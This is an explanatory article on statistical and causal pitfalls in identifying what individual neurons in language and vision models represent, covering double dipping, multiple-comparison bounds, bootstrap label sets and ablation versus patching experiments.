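Even for a single neuron, ten examples per group may be too few to estimate the size of an effect. The test of the country neuron used four groups of words and required a country effect of at least 1.0. With ten words per group and a standard deviation of 1 within groups, the 95% interval for that effect is about ±0.6. The interval for the interaction is about ±1.3, because calculating the country effect halves the error from each group's average and calculating the interaction does not. An interaction of 1.4 would therefore be barely distinguishable from zero, and halving its interval would take 40 words per group.

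### Using the same examples twice

A researcher who uses twenty words to find four perfect neurons can't confirm them with the same twenty words, because the neurons were selected for their scores on those words. Reusing data this way is called circular analysis, or double dipping. It also exaggerates real effects, because a neuron is more likely to be selected when noise in the sample raises its score.

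*Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) examined 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008. It found at least one circular analysis in 57 of them (42%) and could not rule one out in another 20.

To show how large the distortion can be, they recorded brain activity while people looked at pictures and judged either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. They used all the recordings to select the small volumes of brain tissue that responded differently to any two conditions. They split the recordings only after this selection, then trained a classifier on one half and tested it on the other. The classifier identified both the kind of object and the judgement task with over 90% accuracy, but the same procedure did equally well on random numbers.

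When the test half was left out of the selection, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. In the real recordings, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, while accuracy for the kind of object fell to about 75%. The original finding about the kind of object was therefore real but exaggerated, and the finding about the task no longer had any support.

The simplest remedy is to select neurons on one half of the examples and test them on the other. With few examples, cross-validation wastes less data. It holds out a different small part each time, but the selection must be repeated each time without that part. Another option is to select neurons by something unrelated to the test. For example, one can select the neurons with the largest sum of average activation with the concept and average activation without it, then test the difference between the two averages. Kriegeskorte and colleagues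 warn that this can still introduce bias if the two groups of examples differ in size, because the smaller group's average is noisier.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Truth Neurons*, split their data in half to look for neurons that help language models choose true answers. They gave six open models 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, each with one true and one false answer. For every question that a model answered correctly, they used integrated gradients to compute each neuron's contribution to the true answer minus its contribution to the false one. They used the first half of the data to select neurons that were among the strongest on at least 40% of the questions, and the second half to test whether each neuron's average difference was above zero.

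They also applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. Splitting the data makes the corrected threshold much less strict. Testing all the neurons of a model the size of Gemma 3 4B at the 5% level would require a p-value below 0.00000014 for each. If the first half of the data narrows them down to 100, the threshold for the second half is 0.0005.

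The split protects this test but not all the later results. In Llama 3.1 8B, setting the 37 selected neurons to zero lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA from 62% to 43%, while zeroing 37 random neurons had no effect. But the researchers had adjusted the cut-off for "strongest" by hand for each model until zeroing the selected neurons made a noticeable difference. They don't mention setting aside separate questions for this. They did no such tuning for the random neurons, so the comparison favours the selected ones. The results on two other benchmarks, TriviaQA and MMLU, are better protected. Accuracy fell there in 11 of 12 cases, although the researchers report no random-neuron control for them.

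The significance tests for the drop in accuracy have the problem that Lazic describes. They compare ten repetitions of the same questions, with the answers in a new random order each time. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, accuracy fell from 50.8% to 49.4%, a difference of about 11 questions, which was statistically significant. The test shows that the order of the answers probably didn't cause the drop, but it doesn't show that the drop would recur with other questions.

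Splitting a dataset also can't remove a cue that both halves share. In TruthfulQA's original multiple-choice version, a simple decision tree could in theory reach 79.6% accuracy without reading the questions, so the researchers used a revised version. With the original, neurons that respond to answer style could have passed in both halves.

### Choosing a concept as learning in reverse

The same problem arises in the search for a neuron's description, where many concepts are tested against one neuron. Yan and colleagues treat this search as machine learning in reverse. Ordinary training starts with a fixed concept, given for example by labels for "cat", and searches for a network that matches it, while this search starts with a fixed neuron and looks for a matching concept. The tools that learning theory provides for analyzing how far performance on a sample can differ from performance on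 the population therefore also apply here.

For a single concept chosen in advance, the argument starts with accuracy, the share of examples on which the neuron is active exactly when the concept is present. Hoeffding's inequality says that in n independent examples, the measured accuracy differs from the true one by r or more with probability at most

$$2e^{-2nr^2}$$

With |C| concepts, one allows each a chance of δ/|C| of missing by that much. The chance that any of them does is then at most the sum, δ. Solving for r gives the margin described earlier, now with m as the effective number of examples:

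$$r=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2m}}$$

For accuracy, m is n. For IoU, m is the number of examples on which the neuron is active or the concept is present, because the others don't affect the score. For AUROC, m is ρ(1 − ρ)n, where ρ is the share of examples that contain the concept.

In a control dataset of 100 examples, half of them with the concept, the margins at 95% confidence are:

| Measure | m | Margin for 1 concept | Margin for 1,000 concepts |
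|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| IoU, if the neuron is active only on examples with the concept | 50 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| AUROC | 25 | 0.27 | 0.46 |

After a search through 1,000 concepts, a measured AUROC of 0.95 is compatible with a true value of 0.49, slightly worse than guessing. For one concept and a measured accuracy of 90%, the usual approximation gives a margin of error of about ±0.06 instead of the worst-case ±0.14. Such approximations are not safe after a search that picks the highest-scoring of many candidates, because the top score may be due to luck.

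The same reasoning applies to a search through neurons for one concept, if the threshold for calling each neuron active is set in advance. For 348,160 neurons and 100 examples, the margin for accuracy is 0.29. The number of examples needed for a given margin grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so going from one concept to 1,000 requires about three times as many examples.

The highest-scoring concept in the search can be worse than the best available one by up to 2r, because its measured score may be r too high while the best concept's is r too low. For accuracy with 100 examples and 1,000 concepts, 2r is 0.46.

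Yan and colleagues checked the theory on artificial data. In one simulation, they drew 1,000 concepts of different frequencies, searched for the one that best matched an artificial neuron, and measured the gap between that concept's true score and the best possible score. Over 1,000 repetitions, this gap shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples for every measure, so halving the gap took about four times as many examples.

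Another simulation compared the measures on a common concept and on a rare one present in 0.1% of examples. Accuracy needed the fewest examples for both concepts, and AUROC came second for the common one. For the rare concept, AUROC and recall were much less reliable than IoU and precision, because AUROC and recall depend on the few examples that contain the concept.

Quick convergence isn't a good reason to prefer accuracy, though. The simulated neuron for the rare concept was active on 90% of the examples with the concept and about 5% of the others, so its accuracy was 95.1%. A neuron that is never active would score higher, at 99.9%. A hand-built set avoids this problem by including equal numbers of examples with and without the concept.

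### A set of concepts instead of one

When the data can't separate the leading concepts, it may be better to report several. Yan and colleagues propose a method for this called Bootstrap Explanation. It repeats the search on bootstrap samples, as in the check on hallucination neurons, and counts how often each concept wins. It then adds concepts to a set, starting with the most frequent winner, until the set accounts for a chosen share of the wins. For example, if the chosen share is 95% and "dog" wins 70 of 100 searches, "animal fur" 20, "cat" eight and "grass" two, the method returns "dog", "animal fur" and "cat", which together won 98.

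The method comes with a guarantee that the set probably contains the right concept. It assumes that this concept is in the list and that its true score exceeds every other by at least some gap Δ. If each search then finds it with probability at least 1 − p, the right concept should win most of the searches when p is small. It can be missing from the set only if it won at most five of the 100, which would be extremely unlikely. (The formula in the theorem and the last line of its proof disagree, with p and 1 − p exchanged, so neither should be used without checking.)

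For accuracy, the margin above gives

$$p=2|C|\,e^{-n\Delta^2/2}$$

With 1,000 concepts, reducing p to 0.05 takes about 530 examples if the right concept leads by 0.2, and about 8,500 if it leads by 0.05. With 100 examples, the formula gives a value of p above 1 unless the lead is at least 0.39, so it provides no guarantee for most small control datasets.

A more basic problem is that the guarantee assumes each search uses fresh examples, when they all resample the same original data. Suppose "dog" matches a neuron slightly better than "animal fur", but the available images happen to favour "animal fur" by a wide margin. Nearly all the resampled datasets will favour it too, and "dog" may never win. The bootstrap can show that a label depends on which of the available examples are used, but it can't correct for a misleading original sample, even with 100 searches.

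Yan and colleagues tried the method on three image classifiers with two ways of finding labels. NetDissect compares a neuron's activity with image regions that people have marked and labelled, while CLIP-Dissect uses the CLIP model to match images with words. The table shows how often the most frequent concept won, and how many concepts it took to cover 90% of the searches, averaged over neurons:

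| Classifier | NetDissect, top concept | NetDissect, concepts for 90% | CLIP-Dissect, top concept | CLIP-Dissect, concepts for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.2% | 2.08 | 66.9% | 3.11 |
| ViT-B/16 | 91.3% | 1.34 | 51.2% | 5.93 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 27.8% | 6.99 | 53.7% | 5.61 |

NetDissect's labels were more stable in two of the classifiers and much less stable in the third, so stability depends on the network as well as the method. In ConvNeXt-Base, the label from a single NetDissect search usually changes when the images are resampled. These experiments measure how much the labels vary, but they can't show how often the sets contain the right concept, because nobody knows the right concept for most of these neurons.

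The method adds little computing time because the activations need to be computed only once. For CLIP-Dissect on ConvNeXt-Base, 100 searches took about 30% longer than one. However, the experiments cover only vision models, and the theory requires a finite list of concepts, so it doesn't directly cover open-ended descriptions written by a language model. The bound also ignores relations between concepts such as "dog" and "animal fur". Yan and colleagues say that using these relations could improve the bound for particular lists.

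### What a hand-built set represents

All these margins assume that the examples are drawn independently from some population, and they describe how well the neuron would match the concept in that population. Control examples are usually chosen to separate the claimed concept from a rival cue, so they aren't a random sample of natural text. A bound computed from them doesn't apply to how often the neuron would respond correctly in news articles, for example.

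Balancing the two groups can by itself create a large difference between results on a control dataset and on natural text. Suppose a neuron is active on 90% of country names and 5% of other words. In a balanced control dataset, about 95% of the words that activate it are countries. If one word in 1,000 is a country in natural text, the figure falls to under 2%, although the neuron behaves the same way. Researchers can correct for this if they know how common countries are, but the choice of words and sentences is harder to correct for, because a template such as "We talked about ___ yesterday" leaves out most of the contexts in which countries occur.

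Researchers can still sample at random from examples they write themselves. For example, they can draw 100 random combinations from a list of 500 countries, cities and other names and a set of templates. The bounds then apply to that list and those templates. To learn about natural text as well, they need a separate random sample of it. That sample must be large if the concept is rare, since getting 100 countries would take about 100,000 random words at the frequency above. Sampling countries and other words separately requires fewer words, and researchers can weight the results by how common each group is.

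A hand-built set can refute a claim about a neuron even if it doesn't represent natural text. If a neuron is claimed to respond only to countries, but ten ordinary personal names activate it just as strongly, the claim is false, however rare names are in natural text. The set needs to be representative when the claim passes the test and we want to estimate how often it would fail on other text.

### No failures in fifty examples

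Even with random sampling, a perfect result on a small set leaves room for many failures. If a neuron fails on a share π of all cases, it will pass n independent tests with probability (1 − π)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with a perfect result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 0.05:

$$\pi_u=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

If a test on 50 examples finds no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 5.8%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives this limit for small medical trials, in which doctors may see no side effects simply because they have treated few patients. For samples of more than 30, *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends an easy-to-remember approximation, 3/n, where n is the number of examples. This gives 6% for 50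 examples. By the same approximation, ruling out a failure rate above 1% takes about 300 examples without a failure.

Only examples on which a particular failure could occur count towards the limit on its rate. If 25 of the 50 words are countries and 25 are not, a perfect score is consistent with the neuron missing up to 11% of countries and, by a separate calculation, responding to up to 11% of other words. One failure in 50 relevant examples raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 5.8% to 9.1%. Researchers who remove that example as "ambiguous" after seeing the result can't use the formula for zero failures.

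## If changing the neurons changes the answer, has the mechanism been found?

A neuron that responds only to countries may still play no part in a model's answers about countries, so researchers also change neurons and see whether the answers change. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire used such an experiment to argue that researchers can study the neurons of modern language models directly. He presents the essay as a working hypothesis. He estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main function when he counts positive and negative activations separately.

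*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) describes an experiment on a group of 18 "Lion King" neurons. The model answered a riddle about the film with "Scar", the lion who kills the father of the hero, Simba. Removing the 18 neurons changed the answer to "Simba" and left "Scar" with a probability of 0.24. When 18 random neurons from the same layers were removed instead, the probability of "Scar" was 0.91.

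The random-neuron control shows that removing 18 random neurons from those layers doesn't do the same damage. This is a weak test, though, because the chosen group came from an attribution graph, a map of which neurons contributed to the answer and to one another. We would therefore expect it to matter more than a random group.

Getting "Simba" instead of an unrelated word may not be stronger evidence that the mechanism has been found. "Simba" is the intermediate step of the riddle, and small language models often stop at the intermediate step without any intervention. When Yavuz gave three of them 20 two-step questions, this was their typical error, for example answering "Denmark" when asked for the capital of the country where *Hamlet* is set. Anything that weakens the second step might therefore turn "Scar" into "Simba", whether or not the neurons have much to do with *The Lion King*.

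Yavuz also notes that Goodfire's write-up doesn't say how the researchers chose the number 18, what they replaced the activations with, or what happens when they remove only part of the group. He couldn't test the same neurons because the model was too large for his hardware. Instead, he ran two studies of 12-neuron groups in much smaller models.

### Twelve neurons that matter for every question

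In the first study, Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capitals by choosing between two options, such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". Yavuz measured the margin, the logit of the correct letter minus that of the other. He searched two layers for neurons whose removal lowered the margin and took the six with the largest measured effects. He then added the next six ranked by activation times gradient, so the group could include neurons with little effect on their own.

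This group met the usual standards. Setting all 12 neurons to zero lowered the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons hardly changed it. Removing several neurons from the group lowered the margin by almost exactly the sum of the drops from removing each one alone. On ten new questions, zeroing the same group lowered the margin by 24%. Neuron 692 in layer 14 had the largest effect on every question, even when Yavuz swapped the options.

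He then replaced the 12 activations with their values on other capital questions, a method known as resampling. This changed the margin by 1% or less, even when the other question had a different correct letter. The neurons therefore contribute about the same to the answer "Paris" as to "Stockholm".

The two interventions disagree because the activations are nearly constant. If the margin changes by g for each unit of a neuron's activation a, then the two methods lower it by

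$$\text{zero ablation: } g\,a(x)\qquad\qquad\text{resampling: } g\,\big(a(x)-a(x')\big)$$

where x is the original question and x′ the other one. Anything the neuron does equally on both questions cancels out in resampling but not in zero ablation. In Yavuz's group, the activations had a typical size of 2.53 and typically differed from their average on the other questions by only 0.12. Zero ablation therefore moved a neuron about 21 times as far as replacing its activation with that average. Dividing the 27% drop by 21 gives 1.3%, or less if some of the changes cancel, which agrees with what Yavuz measured.

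A constant activation can't indicate whether A or B is correct, so perhaps these neurons support the correct letter by amplifying a signal from elsewhere in the model. Suppose the margin is a neuron's activation times a signal that the rest of the model computes from the question. With an activation of 2.5 and a signal of 2, the margin is 5. Setting the neuron to zero removes the whole margin, even though all the information about Paris is in the signal. Replacing 2.5 with 2.4, the neuron's value on another question, only reduces the margin to 4.8.

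Such a neuron is a necessary part of the mechanism, but calling it a "Paris neuron" would be wrong. The neurons could still carry something that all capital questions share, such as the topic of capitals or the need to answer with a letter, because Yavuz's replacement values all came from capital questions. Values from questions about currencies, or from questions without answer options, would help test this.

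Setting neurons to zero is right when the aim is to delete them, as in the audit that removed 30% of a model's rows, because a deleted neuron contributes nothing. It is less suitable for finding out what neurons represent. The experiments that switched off hallucination neurons would be easier to interpret if the researchers had also set those neurons to the values they take on other questions.

### From Scar to Simba

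Yavuz's second study used two-step questions, so that a change in the answer would be better evidence about content. He wrote 20 chains such as Eiffel Tower → France → Paris, in which the middle item is the bridge. Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B each answered nearly all the single-step questions correctly, but only 11 or 12 of the 20 two-step questions. For each model, Yavuz kept the 10 or 11 chains that it answered correctly with a margin of at least one logit, measured as the logit of the answer's first token minus that of the bridge's first token.

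This time he selected neurons for their effect under patching. As the model processed the question "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", he replaced the activations of 12 neurons with those from a run on "Who is the main character of The Lion King?". He counted the answer as flipped if the model then preferred "Simba" to "Scar". He also tried every smaller subset of the 12 neurons.

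| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Flipped by the 12 selected neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Flipped by 12 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Written answer starts with the bridge | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Fewest neurons that flip the answer, median (range) | 4 (1–6) | 2 (1–8) | 2 (1–7) |
| Flipped chains with two separate subsets that each flip the answer | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

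These are pilot-scale results from a single author, with one random group per question and no model above 2 billion parameters. Some written answers also changed less clearly than others. When asked for the country of the city where the Beatles formed, the patched Qwen model output "Liverpool, England", which starts with the bridge but still contains the right answer.

Patching pushed the models towards the bridge as well as away from the answer: it raised the bridge's logit by a median of 4.1 and lowered the answer's by 3.7. Zeroing a separately selected group of neurons lowered the answer's logit more, by 5.4, and raised the bridge's less, by 2.7. Zero ablation wasn't misleading in this second study in the same way as before. In Qwen, zeroing that group lowered the margin by 1.31 times its original size, and giving it values from another chain lowered it by 1.37 times. These neurons clearly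 respond to something that differs between questions.

Part of the patching effect is general disruption, though. When Yavuz patched the selected neurons with values from a combined question in a different chain, the margin fell by 0.85 to 0.92 times its original size, depending on the model. With values from the matching first-step question, it fell by 1.52 to 1.89 times. So roughly half of the effect doesn't require the right bridge, although the estimates are uncertain. For Qwen, the 95% interval for the mismatched values runs from 0.02 to 1.40. An answer flips only if the margin falls by more than its original size, so in a typical chain, the matching values flipped the answer and the mismatched ones didn't.

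Even the matching values don't show that the model passes through "Simba" on its way to "Scar". Yavuz copied the activations from the last token of the first-step question, just as the model was about to answer "Simba". The neurons may only promote the word "Simba" as an output. Copying them would then make the model say "Simba" even if it had found "Scar" without using the bridge.

A more informative test would replace one bridge with another. When the prompt asks for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is, for example, one could set the neurons to the values they have when the bridge is Spain. The answer should change from Paris to Madrid if the neurons carry the intermediate step, and to "Spain" if they only promote words.

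The two studies also differ in how their results transfer. The capital neurons had nearly the same effect on new questions. The bridge neurons had a similar pattern of effects on rewordings of their own question, but on other chains they lowered the margin by only 9% to 18%. Broad transfer would support a claim about "neurons for answering multiple-choice questions", but for a claim about *The Lion King* it would suggest that the neurons are too general.

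### How many of the neurons are needed?

A group of 12 neurons has 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, including the empty one (a group of 18 has 262,144). Yavuz measured all 4,096, which catches effects that testing neurons one at a time can miss.

Flipping the answer rarely required patching the full group. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that worked had four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. In some other chains, a single neuron was enough. The effect usually grew smoothly as Yavuz patched more neurons, so there was no natural point at which a group became complete.

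In 17 of the 28 flipped chains, two subsets with no neuron in common could each flip the answer. Yavuz identified these subsets by their margins, without checking what the models wrote. He did check the output for four of the four-neuron subsets that flipped Qwen's *Lion King* answer, and the model wrote "Simba" each time. But all four contained the same two neurons, so they are more like variations on one group than separate groups.

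Whether a group of neurons contains separate subsets that can each change the answer depends partly on how close the model already was to changing it. Suppose that each of 12 neurons lowers the margin by 1 and that the effects add up. If the original margin is 3.5, any four neurons flip the answer, so the group contains three separate subsets. If the margin is 7.5, flipping the answer takes eight neurons, and any two sets of eight must share at least four. The group looks redundant at the smaller margin and indispensable at the larger one, even though each neuron has the same effect in both cases.

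Yavuz's data show this pattern. Separate subsets existed in 13 of the 15 flipped chains with a margin below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 with a higher margin. He chose the cut-off after seeing the Qwen results, so the difference needs testing on new chains.

Small margins are only part of the explanation. If effects simply add up, two separate subsets can each flip the answer only when the whole group lowers the margin by more than twice its original size. Across the seven chains that Yavuz could test in all three models, Gemma's median drop was 1.80 times the margin, so the drop can have exceeded twice the margin in at most three. Yet five chains had separate subsets that each flipped the answer. In at least two of those five, either the neurons have a smaller combined effect than their separate effects suggest, or some neurons in the group counteract the others. The first explanation fits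 Yavuz's finding that subsets had on average about 80% of the summed effects of their members, as we would expect if some neurons partly substitute for one another.

The count of 17 could be too low for the models as a whole, because Yavuz looked for alternatives only among the 12 neurons he had already selected. Even in a chain where all flipping subsets overlap, a group of neurons outside the 12 might flip the answer.

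### More than one mechanism

If two explanations fit all the evidence, the evidence can't show which one is right, a problem researchers call non-identifiability. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues looked for it in networks small enough for them to list every candidate explanation. According to Yavuz, they found that explanations were generally not unique. Several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations.

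Suppose a network takes two binary inputs and should output 1 when exactly one of them is 1. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Or it could check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and output 1 if either is true. The two procedures have different intermediate steps but give the same output for every input, so testing more inputs can't distinguish them.

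Looking inside the network helps if it contains only one of the procedures. If it contains both, and either alone can produce the right output, each would pass as the circuit for the task. Agreement between searches doesn't solve this, because they might all find the same one and miss the other.

Larger models can also have several circuits for one task. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen and colleagues, 2026), which Yavuz cites, found structurally different circuits for the same task in large language models. Each was small and reproduced the behaviour well. In one of them, no single connection was essential.

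Yavuz's separate subsets may look like another example, but sets of neurons that change an answer aren't the same as sets that can produce it. Take the two identical neurons from the beginning, A and B, which are both 1 when a concept is present. Compare a network that outputs the larger of the two values with one that outputs the smaller:

| Output | Smallest sets that break the signal when set to zero | Smallest sets that carry the signal when all else is zero |
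|---|---|---|
| max(A, B) | A and B together | A alone, or B alone |
| min(A, B) | A alone, or B alone | A and B together |

The first network has two circuits, and breaking them requires removing both neurons. The second has one circuit, and removing either neuron breaks it. If removing either of two separate sets of neurons changes the answer, both sets could therefore belong to a single mechanism. The same is true of patching, although patching also pushes the model towards a particular new answer. To count circuits, researchers need to keep a set of neurons intact and ablate everything else.

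An intervention can also activate a mechanism that the model wasn't using. Yavuz mentions two early examples. Wang and colleagues found backup attention heads in GPT-2 small that take over when the main ones are ablated. McGrath and colleagues found that later layers can compensate for the loss of earlier ones, which they named the Hydra effect. So if ablating a neuron does little damage, the neuron may still have helped produce the answer in the intact model, because a backup may have replaced it.

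### Keeping only the circuit

Arora and colleagues kept a set of neurons and ablated the rest. For subject-verb agreement, they selected neurons using 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence types and tested them on 40 other pairs. Keeping about 200 neurons preserved almost all of Llama's preference for the right verb when all other MLP neurons were set to their average values.

They also tested the reverse, ablating only the circuit and leaving the other neurons active. They call the result completeness:

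$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,[m(\text{model without the circuit})-m(\varnothing)]}{\mathbb{E}\,[m(\text{model})-m(\varnothing)]}$$

As before, m(∅) is the value with every unit in question ablated. Despite the name, a score of 0 is best, because nothing outside the circuit can then sustain the behaviour. In the max(A, B) network, with zero ablation, neuron A alone would have a perfect faithfulness of 1. But its completeness would also be 1, the worst possible score here, which reveals that B duplicates A and still carries the signal when A is ablated.

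Llama's circuit of about 200 neurons did nearly perfectly on both tests, which is much stronger evidence than a changed answer. A second circuit that shares no neurons with it is unlikely, because that circuit would have to work when the neurons in neither circuit are set to their averages but fail when they are active. Other circuits that share many neurons with this one are still possible. The tests also don't establish what each neuron represents.

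The design also avoids the problem with the capital neurons. The main experiments compare matched sentences, so a neuron with the same activation on both gets a score of zero. Leaving it out of the circuit does no harm, because the test then fixes its activation at its average.

This also limits what "200 neurons are enough" means. Those neurons are enough to choose between singular and plural while all other MLP neurons stay at their usual levels and the attention layers work normally. Deleting the other neurons would produce a very different model, probably one that couldn't choose a verb at all.

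Arora and colleagues also studied questions that require two steps, from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. They found small sets of neurons that encode single steps, such as city to state, and could change the model's output by steering them (setting their activations to chosen values). This supports the claim that some neurons encode intermediate steps and influence the answer. Yavuz examined, in his own two-step chains, whether all the neurons in such a set are necessary and whether other sets would work equally well.

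A small circuit for one grammatical choice doesn't show that a model needs few neurons overall. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to Cammarata's essay, measured how many neurons Qwen3.6-35B-A3B needs to predict ordinary text. This model switches on only some of its experts for each token. Keeping the strongest activations within those experts and setting the other 92.2% to zero raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%.

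That result comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a pseudonymous blog post, measured 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% increase in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that the number needed was about twenty times as high, which leaves far more to explain.

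### Using one explanation among several

Researchers who accept that an explanation isn't unique can still argue that it is useful. To predict or change what a model does, they need neurons that work, and it may not matter that others would work too. Lazaridis and colleagues used such neurons to reduce repetition loops, although their neuron rankings hardly agreed between recordings.

Tigges and colleagues had AI agents write descriptions of neurons, then tested whether another model could use them to predict the neurons' activity. Given only a description, the model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage when the comparison was random text. Random text is an easy comparison, like the mushrooms and puppies that served as controls for the sailboat neuron. In a harder test, the researchers ablated neurons and replaced their strong activations with values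 predicted from the descriptions. This undid 73% of the damage they considered recoverable. Agents could also use the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons for detection and control based on what activates them and what they add to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches did, though usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with them worked about as well as using trained methods. These results could hold even if other neurons could be used for the same tasks.

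When a behaviour has several explanations, how useful one of them is depends on whether the goal is to switch the behaviour on or off. In the max(A, B) network, a researcher who knows only about A could switch the behaviour on but not off.

Factual knowledge seems to be similar. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Models recall facts through several paths, and the neurons involved generally represent related concepts. A fact with several paths can still be understood, but finding one path isn't enough to remove the fact. The *Lion King* answer may have been easier to break because language models often fail at two-step questions anyway.

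Their posts also describe a neuron that someone could easily mislabel after an intervention. Neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B promotes the name "John", both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking program John the Ripper. Someone who switched it off and saw the model fail to name the Gospel's author might call it a Bible neuron. A question about password cracking would show the mistake, but few people would think to ask one.

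The difference between switching on and switching off matters especially for safety. Developers sometimes train models to "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, such as how to carry out cyberattacks. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the unlearning methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. So a model's failure to give the dangerous answer is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

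In the Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, raises a related doubt about Cammarata's essay. He worries that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does but will find it hard to guarantee that they understand all of it. A partial understanding can be enough to predict an answer or steer a model towards one. But to claim that a model can't do something, researchers would also have to rule out circuits they haven't found.
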